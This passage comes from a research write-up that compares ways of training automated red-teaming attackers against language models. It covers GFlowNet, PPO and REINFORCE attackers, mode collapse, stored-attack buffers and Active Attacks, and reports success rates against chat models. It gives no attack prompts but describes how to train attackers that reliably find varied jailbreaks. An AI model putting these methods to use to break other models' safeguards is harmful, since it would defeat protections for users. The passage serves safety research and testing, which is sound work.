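Comparing the two versions gives evidence about the updates, because both use the same R and so have the same optimal policy. In the last row, one found 67 distinct attacks and the other found 108. Two other ways of avoiding the estimate of Z, which used the batch's mean or median instead, found 106 and 110. All four would produce the same attacker if training were perfect, so the gap must come from imperfect training. Each result appears to be reported as a single number, and the full method scored 121 in this experiment but 134 in the main comparison, so a difference of 40 is probably real and a difference of 5 probably isn't.

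GFlowNets can collapse too, as Yun and colleagues' examples show. Kwon and colleagues' proof suggests one reason. They show that the pairwise loss, averaged over attacks that the policy itself writes, equals twice the variance of ln π(x) − ln R(x). For two equally good attacks, this gives:

| Split between the attacks | Loss |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.87 |
| 99.9999% and 0.0001% | 0.0004 |

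A nearly complete collapse has almost the same loss as a perfect result, because the policy hardly ever samples the attack it has dropped. The proof guarantees a varied optimum only if every text keeps some probability, and in practice meeting that condition isn't enough. Both Kwon and colleagues and Lee and colleagues therefore also train on stored attacks from earlier in the run.

### Finding attacks and continuing to write them

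Lee and colleagues also separated the search for attacks from the training of the final attacker. They saved the successful and fluent prompts that the GFlowNet wrote during training, then fine-tuned the original attacker on them with equal weight on each. Against Gemma 2B, this raised the attack success rate from 11.6% to 85.2%. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, they had saved 9,021 such prompts from the GFlowNet's training, although its final policy wrote few toxic ones.

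The final policy can therefore be a poor record of the attacks found during training. A tester could keep some variety, even if the attacker collapses, by saving attacks during the run. This also affects how to read the published scores, because Hong and colleagues pooled prompts from all of training, while the three later papers sampled finished attackers.

When Lee and colleagues varied β, the GFlowNet lost much of either its variety or its success, while the retrained attackers kept both across the same settings. The trade-off that Perez and colleagues saw when they weakened the KL penalty is therefore not a fixed property of the target model, at least for these targets.

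*Active Attacks* extends the idea of changing the target. Every 1,000 training steps, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned the target model to refuse the attacks collected so far, reset the attacker to its starting point and emptied its store of old attacks. They then trained a final attacker on the prompts from all rounds. The variety of attacks kept rising for about five rounds, and the fine-tuning added only about 6% to the GFlowNet training time. Success against the four untouched target models averaged 88.8%, compared with 96.6% for the GFlowNet alone.

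Yun and colleagues describe this as finding local groups of attacks step by step and then combining them. Each round's attacker may still narrow, with the variety coming from combining several narrow attackers that were pushed towards different subjects. This is compatible with Tava's result, where a changing target delayed the narrowing without stopping it. But the target update and the reset happened together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

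### What a fair comparison would need

The biggest problem with these comparisons is that the attackers were not trained on the same objective. Lee and colleagues describe REINFORCE as maximising the judge's average score minus a KL penalty, but their GFlowNet uses the average logarithm of the score. Suppose the reference model writes two attacks equally often. One draws a reply scored at 0.99 half the time and at 0.01 otherwise, while the other always draws 0.6. Their average scores are 0.5 and 0.6, so at β = 0.1 the KL-penalised optimum produces the steady attack only 2.7 times as often as the other. With the average logarithm, it produces the steady attack about 60 million times as often. The GFlowNet was therefore trained towards a very different set of attacks.

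The other two papers have the same problem. Yun and colleagues describe REINFORCE as optimising the judge's score alone and list a β only for the GFlowNet. Kwon and colleagues describe their PPO baseline as maximising reward and entropy. A gap between one of these baselines and a GFlowNet could be due to the missing or different penalty just as easily as to the training updates.

The GFlowNet training setups also encouraged variety in other ways. In Kwon and colleagues' setup, a third of each batch came from a store of earlier attacks, and a prompt was added to the store only if its similarity to those already there was below 0.4. Lee and colleagues drew about half of the GFlowNet's training samples from a store and sampled some of the rest at higher or lower temperatures. Plain PPO used neither a store nor varied temperatures, so its narrow range of attacks could partly reflect weaker exploration.

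Training length matters because the theory predicts that the leading attack can keep becoming more frequent long after most attacks succeed. Yun and colleagues sensibly gave every reinforcement learning method the same number of reward queries. Hong and colleagues trained all methods for the number of epochs that the first method to reach a high average reward needed. Neither rule compares attackers at the same success rate, so a method that learns quickly has more time to narrow its range of attacks. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, REINFORCE ran for more than five days and the GFlowNet for less than two, but the time per update may have differed.

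Finally, the researchers who ran the baselines had a reason to tune their own method more carefully. PPO with novelty rewards did well in Hong and colleagues' paper and badly in the three papers that proposed an alternative. This could happen without bad faith. Hong and colleagues warn that the weight of the novelty rewards may have to change with the model and task, so anyone who reuses their settings on a new target could get a poor result.

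A fair comparison would start every attacker from the same reference model and use the same target model, judge, reward and access to stored attacks. Researchers would try several values of β for each method, run each setting at least ten times, and compare attackers at matched success rates. They would check a sample of the successful attacks by hand, then measure variety on equal numbers of successful attacks, counting subjects and tactics separately.

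To separate the effect of the objective from that of the updates, researchers could train a KL-penalised PPO attacker and a GFlowNet towards the same target distribution π*, with no stored attacks for either. The problem would need to be small enough to calculate π* exactly. If both attackers ended up as narrow as π*, the objective would be enough to explain the collapse. If PPO ended up much narrower than π* and the GFlowNet did not, the policy-gradient updates would be the cause.
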